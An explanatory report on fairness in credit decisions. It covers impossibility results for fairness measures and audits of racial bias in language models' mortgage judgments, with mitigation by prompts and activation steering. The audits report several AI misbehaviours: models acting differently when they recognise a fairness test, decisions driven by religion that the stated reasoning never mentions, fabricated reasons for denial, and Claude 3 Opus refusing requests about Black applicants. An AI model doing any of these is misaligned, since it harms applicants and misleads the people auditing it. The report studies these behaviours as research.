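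Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for repayers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

The proof can be short. Let S₁ be the average score of repayers and S₀ that of defaulters, the same in both groups. A calibrated score averages to the base rate, so

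p × S₁ + (1 − p) × S₀ = p

must hold for both values of p. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives S₁ − S₀ = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every repayer must have a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. In the example, repayers average 0.87 in A and 0.75 in B, while defaulters average 0.51 and 0.37.

Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ between groups, no useful but imperfect score can have any two of these properties across groups: the same distribution of scores overall, the same distribution among repayers and among defaulters, and the same meaning for each score. Less demanding measures can be combined. For example, *Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) examined six common measures and found 12 combinations that can be met together but to which none of the other measures can be added. None of these combinations has more than three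 measures.

### How close a lender can come

These proofs concern exact equality, which regulators and lenders are unlikely to insist on. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed the two error rates and precision to differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. They found many solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20. They tried 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race across five real datasets, and found a solution for all but three. In a dataset of 30,000 bank customers in Taiwan, default rates for men and women differed by 3.3 points, and a solution existed however many people the model selected.

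This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because Bell and colleagues used a program that chose people whose outcomes it already knew. They showed that a fair set of people exists, but did not show how to find a model that would pick them before their outcomes are known.

Near-equality can also be a poor goal. The lender in the example could get all three gaps within 5 points by lending only to people who scored 0.96, approving all 200 of them in B and 275 of the 600 in A. It would approve 33% of repayers in A and 32% in B, along with 5.5% of defaulters in A and 2% in B. In both groups, 4% of approved borrowers would default. But the lender would turn away two thirds of the people who would repay.

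A more accurate model would be a better way to bring all three gaps within 5 points. It would do so if it approved 90% of repayers in both groups, along with 38 defaulters in A and 60 in B.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy helps. They add up the gaps in error rates and the gaps in repayment rates (among both approved and denied applicants), each with a suitable weight. The total equals the mean squared error of the decisions, read as forecasts of repayment, times the difference between a group's share of defaulters and its share of repayers. In the example this is

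0.132 × (0.667 − 0.429) = 0.0315

and error rates account for 45% of it. The last row of the table above removes that part by denying 100 more people in group A. However, the decisions become less accurate, so the total rises by 8%, and all of it now consists of unequal repayment rates. Elzayn and Goldin saw the same pattern when they tried standard fairness methods on real data. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in this sum, so a small total doesn't prove that a lender is fair.

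Matsui Smola and Smola give a lower limit for a different pair of gaps:

approval gap + larger error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

For the lender in the example, the right side is 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.30), or 12 points. The left side is now 22 + 10 = 32 points, so the lender can reduce it by 20 points before it has to lose any ability to tell repayers from defaulters. Denying those 100 people in group A brings the left side down to exactly 12 points.

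The same paper's main theorem, however, is that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite checklist of fairness measures and still fail some other one. But the theorem counts almost any statistical difference between the groups as a failure, including many that nobody would call unfair, so it is a weak reason to stop measuring. It is still a good reason to choose measures carefully.

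### Equal rates can hurt the group they are meant to help

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error-rate measures even when a lender can meet them. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, an accurate model with a single cutoff will produce different error rates, as in the example. Equalising those rates means treating people with the same risk differently. The lender would newly deny 100 people in group A who each have an 80% chance of repaying, while approving 360 people in group B with the same chance, and the denials would not give anyone in B an additional loan.

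They recommend that lenders estimate risk as accurately as possible and then apply one cutoff to everyone. They would let lenders use protected characteristics where this makes the estimates more accurate, but US lenders are not allowed to do so.

The lender could instead approve more people in group B, but the new borrowers may suffer. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to credit scores after a loan. Suppose repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The lender's present decisions then raise the average credit score in group B by 12 points. The table shows what happens if the lender approves more people in B, starting with those the model rates highest, until B matches A:

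| Measure that B now meets | Extra loans in B | Extra defaults | Change in B's average credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (present decisions) | 0 | 0 | +12.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 150 | 90 | +1.5 |
| Demographic parity | 220 | 144 | −5.8 |

Liu and colleagues prove that both measures can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the numbers. In some settings, including this one, demographic parity causes a decline and equal opportunity does not. Their model assumes that a denial does not harm the applicant, though they note that such harm could be added. The harm could be large for someone who needs a car to get to work.

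The strongest reply is that the lender may underestimate how often people in group B repay. In that case the extra loans do less harm, and Liu and colleagues found that the measures cause a decline in a narrower range of cases. In the example, if the applicants rated 0.40 would really repay 80% of the time, each extra loan to them would raise the borrower's credit score by 10 points on average.

A single cutoff also does little for good borrowers whose records are too thin or noisy to earn a high score. Blattner and Nelson found that this problem is worse for minority applicants. Measuring equal opportunity can reveal the problem, which a calibration check cannot detect. A gap in equal opportunity is probably more useful as a reason to investigate the model than as a target.

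### When the repayment record is itself unfair

Every group measure except demographic parity and the four-fifths ratio depends on an accurate record of who repaid. Chouldechova warns that such records can mislead. The COMPAS data record new arrests, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and error rates calculated from those data are wrong.

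Loan defaults are probably easier to record than crimes, but the record lacks outcomes for denied applicants. Suppose the lender assumes that 320 of the 440 people it denied in group B would have defaulted, but 100 of those 320 would have repaid. The true base rate of repayment in B is then 70%, and the lender approved only 69% of the group's good borrowers (480 of 700) when it thought it had approved 80%. The default rate among approved borrowers stays at 14.3%, so the lender can't detect the mistake from that rate.

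Base rates can also be accurate and still reflect injustice. If past discrimination left families in group B with less money to fall back on, more of them will default after losing a job. Someone who thinks the base rates reflect injustice may prefer demographic parity or counterfactual fairness, because under either measure a difference in repayment is not enough to justify a difference in lending decisions.

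Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that imposing a mathematical measure of fairness does not generally repair flawed data, and that lenders should take more care over what they predict and how they record it. But they accept that using different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

If a lender's records understate how often group B repays, lending more to group B is both fairer and more profitable. If the records are accurate, more loans on the same terms will bring more defaults, and cheaper credit or help with a deposit may do more good.

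A lender can compute default rates among approved borrowers once they have had time to repay. Equal opportunity is harder to measure because it also covers people who would have repaid but were denied a loan. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents shields that can enforce equal opportunity, but a shield needs each person's true outcome after the decision, which a lender can only estimate for people it denied.

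## Do language models judge identical applicants differently by race?

A test with counterfactual pairs (here, applications that differ only in a signal of race) needs no record of who repaid, whereas measuring equal opportunity does. The design comes from research on employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a Black-sounding or White-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks. Because the names were assigned at random, better qualifications could not explain the difference.

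Résumé studies can only compare averages over many employers, because an employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. A language model retains nothing between separate requests, so a tester can give it two versions of a loan file that differ only in a detail indicating race. If the tester also turns down the randomness in the model's answers, a different answer almost certainly comes from the changed detail. However, the test only detects disparate treatment, so a model can pass it and still deny far more Black applicants because of short credit histories.

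### 6,000 versions of 1,000 mortgages

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 real mortgage applications from the 2022 HMDA data. The data lack credit scores, so they assigned each application three (640, 715 and 790). They then labelled the applicant as Black or White at each score, which made 6,000 versions in all. Each prompt included details such as income, loan amount, property value, debt-to-income ratio and state, with race on its own line. The model had to answer 1 to approve or 0 to reject, and pick an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

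Their main model was GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's most capable in April 2024 and now several generations old. They estimated the effect of race with this regression:

approval = β₁ × credit score + β₂ × Black + loan effect + error

The loan effect controls for everything the six versions of an application share, so β₂ is the average difference in approval rate between otherwise identical Black and White applicants. The estimate was −0.085. The model approved about 96% of the White versions and 87% of the Black ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding.

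Bowen and colleagues also expressed the gap in credit-score points. A score 61 points higher raised the approval rate by 4.3 points, so being Black cost as much as losing

8.5 / 4.3 × 61 ≈ 120 points

of credit score. That figure is so high partly because GPT-4 Turbo gave the credit score little weight when approving loans. It gave the score much more weight when setting interest rates. Black applicants got rates 0.35 percentage points higher, which equals a loss of only about 30 points.

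The model approved Hispanic applicants slightly less often than applicants with no stated race (by 1.2 points), and Asian applicants about as often. It approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds but did not treat men and women differently.

The gap was larger for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, the approval rate for Black applicants was 13.3 percentage points lower and their interest rate was about 0.47 points higher. The higher rate adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years on an average loan of $334,000. Part of the pattern in approvals arises because the model approved nearly every strong application, which left little room for a racial gap among them. When Bowen and colleagues measured the gap in odds instead of percentage points, the odds of approval were about 70% lower for Black applicants, and most of the extra penalty on risky loans disappeared. The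 gap in interest rates also grew with risk, and rates have no comparable ceiling that would explain it.

The same test gave very different results on other models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | White versions approved | Black versions approved | Extra interest for Black versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 0.24 |
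| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 0.37 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |

On average, the racial gap in approvals was equivalent to about 52 points of credit score. The two Llama models approved almost everyone, so their equal approval rates are little evidence of equal treatment. All eight models charged Black applicants more.

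Claude 3 Opus also often refused to answer when the applicant was Black, sometimes on the grounds that lending decisions should not involve race. Even with up to ten attempts per application, it answered only 74% of the requests about Black applicants, compared with nearly all of those about White applicants. In a real lending system, such refusals could delay Black applicants' loans.

To check whether GPT-4 Turbo was responding to a real difference in risk, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to later payment records. Black borrowers did not fall behind on payments significantly more often, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percentage points. When the file included the borrower's true race, the model charged Black borrowers 0.43 percentage points more than others with similar credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios. Without race in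 the file, the difference was 0.06 points and could have been chance. The difference in the real lenders' rates was 0.03 points. Charging someone more because of race is disparate treatment even if race predicts default.

### Five open models, from the inside

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five language models what interest rate to offer 197 simulated mortgage applicants. The models were current in July 2024 and open, so researchers can inspect their internal calculations as well as their answers. Sparse application files gave only the credit score and a signal of race, while fuller ones added income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. The files signaled race either by stating it or by naming the applicant's university, which was Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students identify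 as Black.

The table shows how much more interest, in percentage points, each model charged the Black or Howard applicant. A minus sign means the model charged that applicant less.

| Model | Stated race, sparse file | Stated race, fuller file | University, sparse file | University, fuller file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
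| Mistral v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Command R | −0.97 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Command R+ | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

With the fuller file, all five models charged Black applicants more on average, but most pairs got identical rates. When the file stated race, the rate differed in 17% to 42% of pairs, depending on the model. The university is a less clear signal of race, because Brigham Young also suggests a religion and a region.

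The results also changed with details that should not matter. With the sparse file, Mistral charged Black applicants 0.31 points more when told it was a White loan officer and 0.37 points less when told it was a Black one. In an even simpler test with only a credit score and race, it set higher interest rates for Black applicants with poor scores but was also more likely to approve them, so the direction of its bias depended on whether it was setting a rate or deciding on approval.

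Cook and Kazinnik then traced how race affected the models' internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers fed each model pairs of sentences, such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence with "white", and subtracted one set of numbers from the other. They used the main pattern in these differences as a "race direction" and measured how closely the numbers for each word in a new application lined up with it. In Mistral, the university's name lined up strongly and the other words hardly at all, which suggests that the model treated the university as a sign of race.

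A model can encode an applicant's race without using it to set the interest rate. But when Cook and Kazinnik shifted the model's internal numbers along the direction that represents race, the average gap in rates shrank by about a third, and by about 70% in the best cases. This is better evidence that the direction affects the rates. These reductions are probably somewhat overstated, because Cook and Kazinnik appear to have chosen the size of the shift using the same applicants on which they measured the result. In every test, the models still gave different rates to some pairs of applicants.

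### Tests of newer models

Later models have produced much smaller gaps. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 12 base files each for hiring, consumer credit and medical triage from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) and put each file under 40 names that signal race and sex. The models rated a file from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four files.

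Before collecting data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men, for each of the three subjects and three question formats. A few of that many comparisons will look significant by chance, so they applied a standard correction, and none of the differences remained significant. The models rated Black credit applicants 0.045 points higher than White ones on the five-point scale. That would count as a clear result in a single test, but chance alone would produce at least one result statistically as strong in about one of every twelve sets of 36 tests.

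Finding no gap means little unless the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore calculated the smallest effect that each comparison would detect four times out of five. It was 0.042 points for credit ratings and 0.132 places for credit rankings. They also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. Their analysis recovered most of a gap of 0.25 or 0.50 places but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 places from zero.

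For yes-or-no decisions in hiring, the limit was 0.47 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect like the 1.3 points Bowen and colleagues found when they signalled race by name. Vohra and Ravikiran give no such limit for loan approvals, and they used only 12 credit files. If most of these were clearly good or clearly bad, changing the name could hardly change the decision. The test is therefore strong evidence against a large general penalty for Black names, but weaker evidence about borderline applicants, who are most likely to lose a loan because of a small bias.

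The order of the files affected rankings about as much as race or sex did. The file listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference could be due to chance. A lender would avoid this problem by deciding on each application separately instead of asking a model to rank a batch.

Other recent tests have found small effects in favour of minority applicants. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate an application for a $10,000 personal loan from 0 to 100. The applicant always had a credit score of 680 and an income of $50,000, but the stated race, sex, age, education and citizenship varied. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than White ones on average. Of the 18 models, 14 rated Black applicants higher, while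 Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower. A one-point difference would rarely change a decision, and because the test used only one set of finances, it does not show how the models treat financially weaker applicants.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They looked for details that changed the models' decisions but rarely appeared in their stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 6 percentage points more often when the file suggested a minority ethnicity, and QwQ-32B approved those with minority-sounding names 2.2 points more often. The researchers reported no hidden effect of race on loan approvals for the other five models.

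In one example, changing a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, but the model never cited religion as a factor in its written reasoning. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. A guardrail that checks only the model's stated reasons would miss the effect of religion on the decision.

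Names can also affect a loan application before anyone decides on it. *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI mortgage assistants, added deposits from named people to bank statements and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude flagged deposits under Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese names in all 120 cases. The question invited guesses, and the test did not measure approvals. But a lender that asks for extra documents whenever a model flags a deposit would burden some ethnic groups more than others.

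### Why the results disagree

The age of the models explains much of the difference in results. The tests that found worse treatment of Black applicants or minority neighbourhoods mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, including the recent audit by Agarwal and colleagues, in which small open models denied applications from minority neighbourhoods up to 20.6 percentage points more often. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a résumé-screening study by Gao and colleagues (2026) in which the bias reversed direction between older and newer models.

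Newer or larger models are not always fairer. OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 had no approval gap, while its successor GPT-4 Turbo had one of 8.5 points. The larger Claude 3 Opus had a much bigger gap than Claude 3 Sonnet. Results can also change under the same model name. When Bowen and colleagues repeated their main test on GPT-4 Turbo three months later, the gap had grown to 13.5 points.

How the file signals race also makes a large difference. Bowen and colleagues tried three signals on GPT-4 Turbo:

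| Signal | Approval gap (percentage points) | Extra interest (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City with a large or small Black population | 0.3 (could be chance) | 0.06 |

Most of the difference between their headline result and Vohra and Ravikiran's could therefore come from the use of names alone. Tests with names are also closer to real lending, where a model may well see a name and address but should not see a line stating the applicant's race. Even with old models, names do not always produce a gap. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports practically equal mortgage approval rates for Black and White names.

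Neighbourhood had a much larger effect in Agarwal and colleagues' audit than city did in Bowen and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that the audit described the neighbourhood with numbers, while a city's name is only weak evidence of who lives there. Another is that the audit used applications that real lenders had denied, and race has more room to affect the decision when an application is weak.

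Missing financial information is a weaker explanation for the mixed results. If models use race to fill in missing facts, giving them more financial information should shrink the racial gap. Cook and Kazinnik found that this happened with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, but the gap grew with Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+. Studies by Chupilkin and by Bowen and colleagues both stated applicants' race and gave fairly full finances, yet got opposite results.

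Whether a model rates applicants one at a time or ranks them side by side probably matters less than some researchers feared. Lukk (2026) found that models handing out charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them individually but penalised some of them when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. The kind of decision requested can still matter. Older models treated applicants differently by race most consistently when setting interest rates, but the tests of newer models asked only for ratings, rankings or approvals, so newer models could still charge Black applicants more while approving them equally often.

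Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered, this time in a new session, and asked what the request was for. When the request contained the same file under four names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when answering in their own words and every time when choosing from a list. When they first answered these requests, the models had ranked the four applicants equally every time.

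Those ties do not prove that the models had a hidden preference, because the instructions allowed ties and the models also gave equal ranks to four files that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Either way, a lender will learn almost nothing from showing a model both halves of a counterfactual pair side by side.

The models' recognition of a fairness test is a poor explanation for the lack of a gap in the other formats. When Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among files of different quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time, and they never mentioned one for single files. When given a list of options, they chose "fairness test" far more often, but they did so even for requests that compared no groups. These answers show only what a model reports afterwards, which may differ from what influenced its decision.

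Recognising a test could matter more in Chupilkin's study, because a loan application that describes someone as "a young Black woman" looks like a test of bias. A model trained to be careful about race might rate her higher for that reason but still treat a Black applicant differently when the only clue to race is an address. Models from 2024 mostly treated Black applicants worse despite equally obvious signals, so recognising a test probably helps only if training has also taught the model how to respond.

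## Does telling or training a language model to be fair remove the bias?

The simplest way to change how a language model responds to race is to tell it to be fair. Bowen and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 Turbo, which had approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical White applicants. They reran the same 6,000 applications with the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared at every credit score, and the interest rate gap fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

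The wording made a difference. Telling the model to comply with fair lending law instead shrank the approval gap by about 70% and the interest gap by about 30%. The "no bias" sentence also lowered the average rate for White applicants by 0.11 points.

This was an easy case for an instruction because the applicant's race had its own line in the file, and the model only had to ignore that line. Bowen and colleagues tested the instruction on only one model and did not test it on files that signalled race by name or city.

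### When the file describes a neighbourhood

Agarwal and colleagues tested fairness instructions on mortgage applications that never mention the applicant's race. They took denied applications from Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods in five states and matched each neighbourhood to a mostly White one with similar income in the same metropolitan area. They then made a second version of each application, changing only the neighbourhood's relative income and the minority share of its population. Four small open models judged both versions of all 8,373 pairs under four prompts, giving 267,936 answers.

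With the first prompt, which had no fairness instruction, Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority version significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. The gap was largest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, at 20.6 percentage points (about 55% against 34%). Mistral-7B had almost no gap.

The other three prompts each added an instruction. The general instruction was to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The explicit one was not to let the neighbourhood's make-up influence the decision or the reasons. The last described the model as a fair lending examiner. The table shows the average gap in denial rates across the 15 combinations, in percentage points.

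| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| General | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Explicit | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The explicit instruction worked best, reducing the average gap across the four models from 6.4 to 4.6 points. But most of that improvement came from Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap widened slightly in Qwen2.5-7B. The examiner role widened the gap in three of the four models. A lender that tested an instruction on one model would have learned little about its effect on another.

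### The reasons for denial

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the stated reasons in pairs where the model had denied both versions. The minority version usually got more reasons, even from Mistral-7B. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, that model gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the minority version and 2.6 for the White version.

Some of the reasons had no basis in the file. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted for financial work, often cited credit history, although the files contained none. For Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, it did so in 53% of minority versions and 46% of White versions. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority versions, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both. An applicant who believed these reasons might spend months fixing the wrong problem.

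The models were probably not copying real lenders. The researchers measured the overlap between a model's reasons and the lender's by dividing the number of reasons both gave by the number either gave. If the lender cited only debt and the model cited debt, collateral and cash, the overlap would be 1/3. The average overlap was between 0.21 and 0.40, and in three of the models it was slightly lower for minority versions, so most of the extra reasons were ones the lender had not given.

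Fairness instructions also changed the reasons given, sometimes for the worse. Under the general instruction, Qwen2.5-7B gave minority versions fewer specific reasons and more often cited "Other", which gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute. For Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, it cited "Other" in 68% of minority versions and 42% of White versions.

Across all four models, with no instruction, "Other" was significantly more common for the minority version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. The count rose to 35 under the general instruction and 29 under the examiner role, but fell to 15 under the explicit instruction. Llama-3.1-8B had shown no gap in how often it cited credit history, but the explicit instruction led it to cite credit history more often for minority versions in 10 of its 15 combinations.

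The audit is good evidence that an instruction can backfire, but weak evidence of how often that would happen in a real lending system. The files lacked credit scores, savings and job histories, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file. Agarwal and colleagues also used a chat format that differs from the ones most of these models were trained on. This could have weakened the fairness instructions in particular, because they were in the opening system message, which may have less effect on a model when the format is unfamiliar. All four models were small, and lenders would more likely use larger ones.

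A lender could also avoid this particular problem by leaving the neighbourhood's minority share out of the prompt, which would be simpler than telling the model to ignore it.

### Why the same instruction works in one test and fails in another

Tests outside lending give similarly uneven results. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) measured bias on questions that hint at a person's group instead of stating it. A fairness instruction reduced the average bias score of open models from 0.31 to 0.13, but the effect varied a lot between models. Showing the models a few worked examples reduced it more, to 0.06. A lender could try this with sample loan files, though correct answers are harder to write for borderline loans than for test questions.

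*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) compared how models judged speakers of African American English and Standard American English. Telling the model to act as an unbiased analyst reduced the gap in its judgments of the two groups by 67% in Claude Haiku but widened it from 1.19 to 1.47 in Llama 3.2. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither a statement encouraging diversity nor a request to explain the reasoning consistently reduced gender bias in a hiring test.

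The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the instruction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job candidates, using real résumés under names that signalled race and sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. These seemed to work when the prompt was short, with racial gaps close to zero. When the researchers added a description of the employer from its public careers page, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to interview Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones, and the gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to about 11 points. Every model that developed a gap favoured Black and female candidates.

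One of the four instructions explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted Black candidates 10.8 points more often when given that instruction. The researchers suspected that the employer's language about diversity caused the gap, but the gap remained when they deleted that language.

Part of the explanation may be that the longer prompt made the models stricter. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the short prompt and only 40% with the employer's description. As in the loan tests, a model that accepts nearly everyone leaves little room for a racial gap. This would also fit Karvonen and Marks's finding that asking the models to reason before answering mostly removed the gap, but that it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A lender should therefore test an instruction on borderline applications,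 with the full prompt it plans to use.

### A smaller gap can hide a changed standard

Suppose an instruction does close the gap between groups. The model may still not be deciding as it would if it had never seen the applicant's race. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured this difference. They took 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, from an existing dataset and made eight versions of each with different combinations of race and gender. A ninth version mentioned neither. They scored each answer by its log-odds,

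log(P(yes) / P(no))

and calculated how far the answers moved, on average, from the answer to the version without race or gender.

| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, but each one moved the answers further from the blind decision. Both models also became more likely to answer "yes" when told to ignore race and gender. In a lending system, that would loosen the standard for everyone, and a lender that checked only the differences between groups could miss it.

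A large change in log-odds doesn't always change the decision. Raising the probability of "yes" from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the log-odds by 2.3, but the answer is "yes" either way. These figures therefore probably overstate how many applicants would get a different result.

Removing race and gender from the file and sending it to a fresh copy of the model worked better, because details the copy never receives cannot affect its answer. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for doing this themselves, but the models seldom used it. When told not to discriminate, they used it in 1% of cases or fewer. When GPT-4.1 did use it after an instruction to ignore race and gender, it left in gendered pronouns a third of the time.

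A lender could remove names and pronouns more reliably with ordinary software before the file reaches the model. This would not help with proxies that the lender needs to keep, such as the property's address.

### What remains inside a model that passes the test

Developers also train language models to avoid discrimination, and some models then treat Black and White names almost identically. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England, examines what happens inside such a model. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the White name and 10 the Black name.

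This does not show that training removed a bias, because Gemma-3 approved every application before that training, leaving no earlier gap to compare.

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked at the list of numbers that each layer of the model produces. For each layer they calculated the average difference between the two versions of an application:

μ = average of (h for the Black name − h for the White name)

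Here h is the layer's list of numbers just before the model answers. The size of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Even at 1,200, μ was only about 1% of the size of h.

To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, they used activation steering, which means changing a model's internal numbers while it processes a request. They added a multiple of μ to the numbers for an application:

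new h = h + α × μ

A positive α moves an application with a White name towards the pattern for Black names, and a negative α does the reverse. The researchers tried this on 100 pairs. The model had approved 32 of the applications with White names. Setting α to 40 in some of the middle layers turned almost all of these approvals into denials.

Moving applications with Black names towards the White pattern, however, rarely turned denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, steering had the most effect on applications with Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering made the answers incoherent before it changed decisions reliably.

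As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group. The internal differences were much smaller, and steering with them changed far fewer decisions. This suggests that the model registers race and not just a change of name. The placebo is a weaker check on the steering result, because a smaller μ multiplied by the same α gives a smaller push. Some of the contrast could therefore come from the size of the push rather than its direction. A test with pushes of equal size would show whether it does.

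### Does a hidden signal count as bias?

Gemma-3 showed no bias in this test, in the ordinary sense of treating applicants differently. A loan officer may guess an applicant's race from a name and still ignore it, and the same could be true of a model. The steering that reversed the decisions was also extreme. If μ is 1% of the size of h, then 40 times μ is about 40% of the size of h, and no real loan application is steered that strongly.

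The asymmetry is also hard to interpret as simple prejudice. If the model linked Black names with default, moving denied Black applicants towards the White pattern should have produced approvals, but it rarely did. Qwen2.5-14B showed the opposite result, which makes it even harder to say what the signal means.

This matters mainly because lenders rewrite prompts, add documents and replace old models, and any of these changes could make a model start using information that it had ignored. Karvonen and Marks saw something similar when a description of the employer brought back gaps in models that had looked fair. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that the equal treatment in Gemma-3 was brittle and that someone could easily undo it on purpose.

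They suggest that regulators could ask AI vendors for steering tests alongside ordinary output audits. A pass-or-fail rule seems premature, because nobody knows how large a steering effect must be to predict unfair decisions. For now, a hidden signal is a good reason to repeat counterfactual tests after every change to the system, but not to reject a model that keeps passing them.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

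Steering can also reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks calculated a direction for race and another for gender in each layer of four open models, using short made-up scenarios. They then moved every application to the midpoint between the two groups:

new h = h − (position of h along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If files with White names average 3 along the race direction and files with Black names average 7, the edit sets every file to 5. Later layers then can't use that direction to tell the groups apart, although some information about race may remain elsewhere in the numbers.

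The edit brought the gaps in the hiring tests, averaged over the four instructions, below 2.5 points and usually below 1. Some combinations of model and instruction still had gaps of up to about 5 points. The edit also worked when the résumé showed race only through membership of a college's alumni group, cutting the racial gap from 7.6 points to about 1 point in Mistral Small and about 2 points in Gemma-3 12B. This is encouraging for lending, where proxies for race are a bigger problem than stated race.

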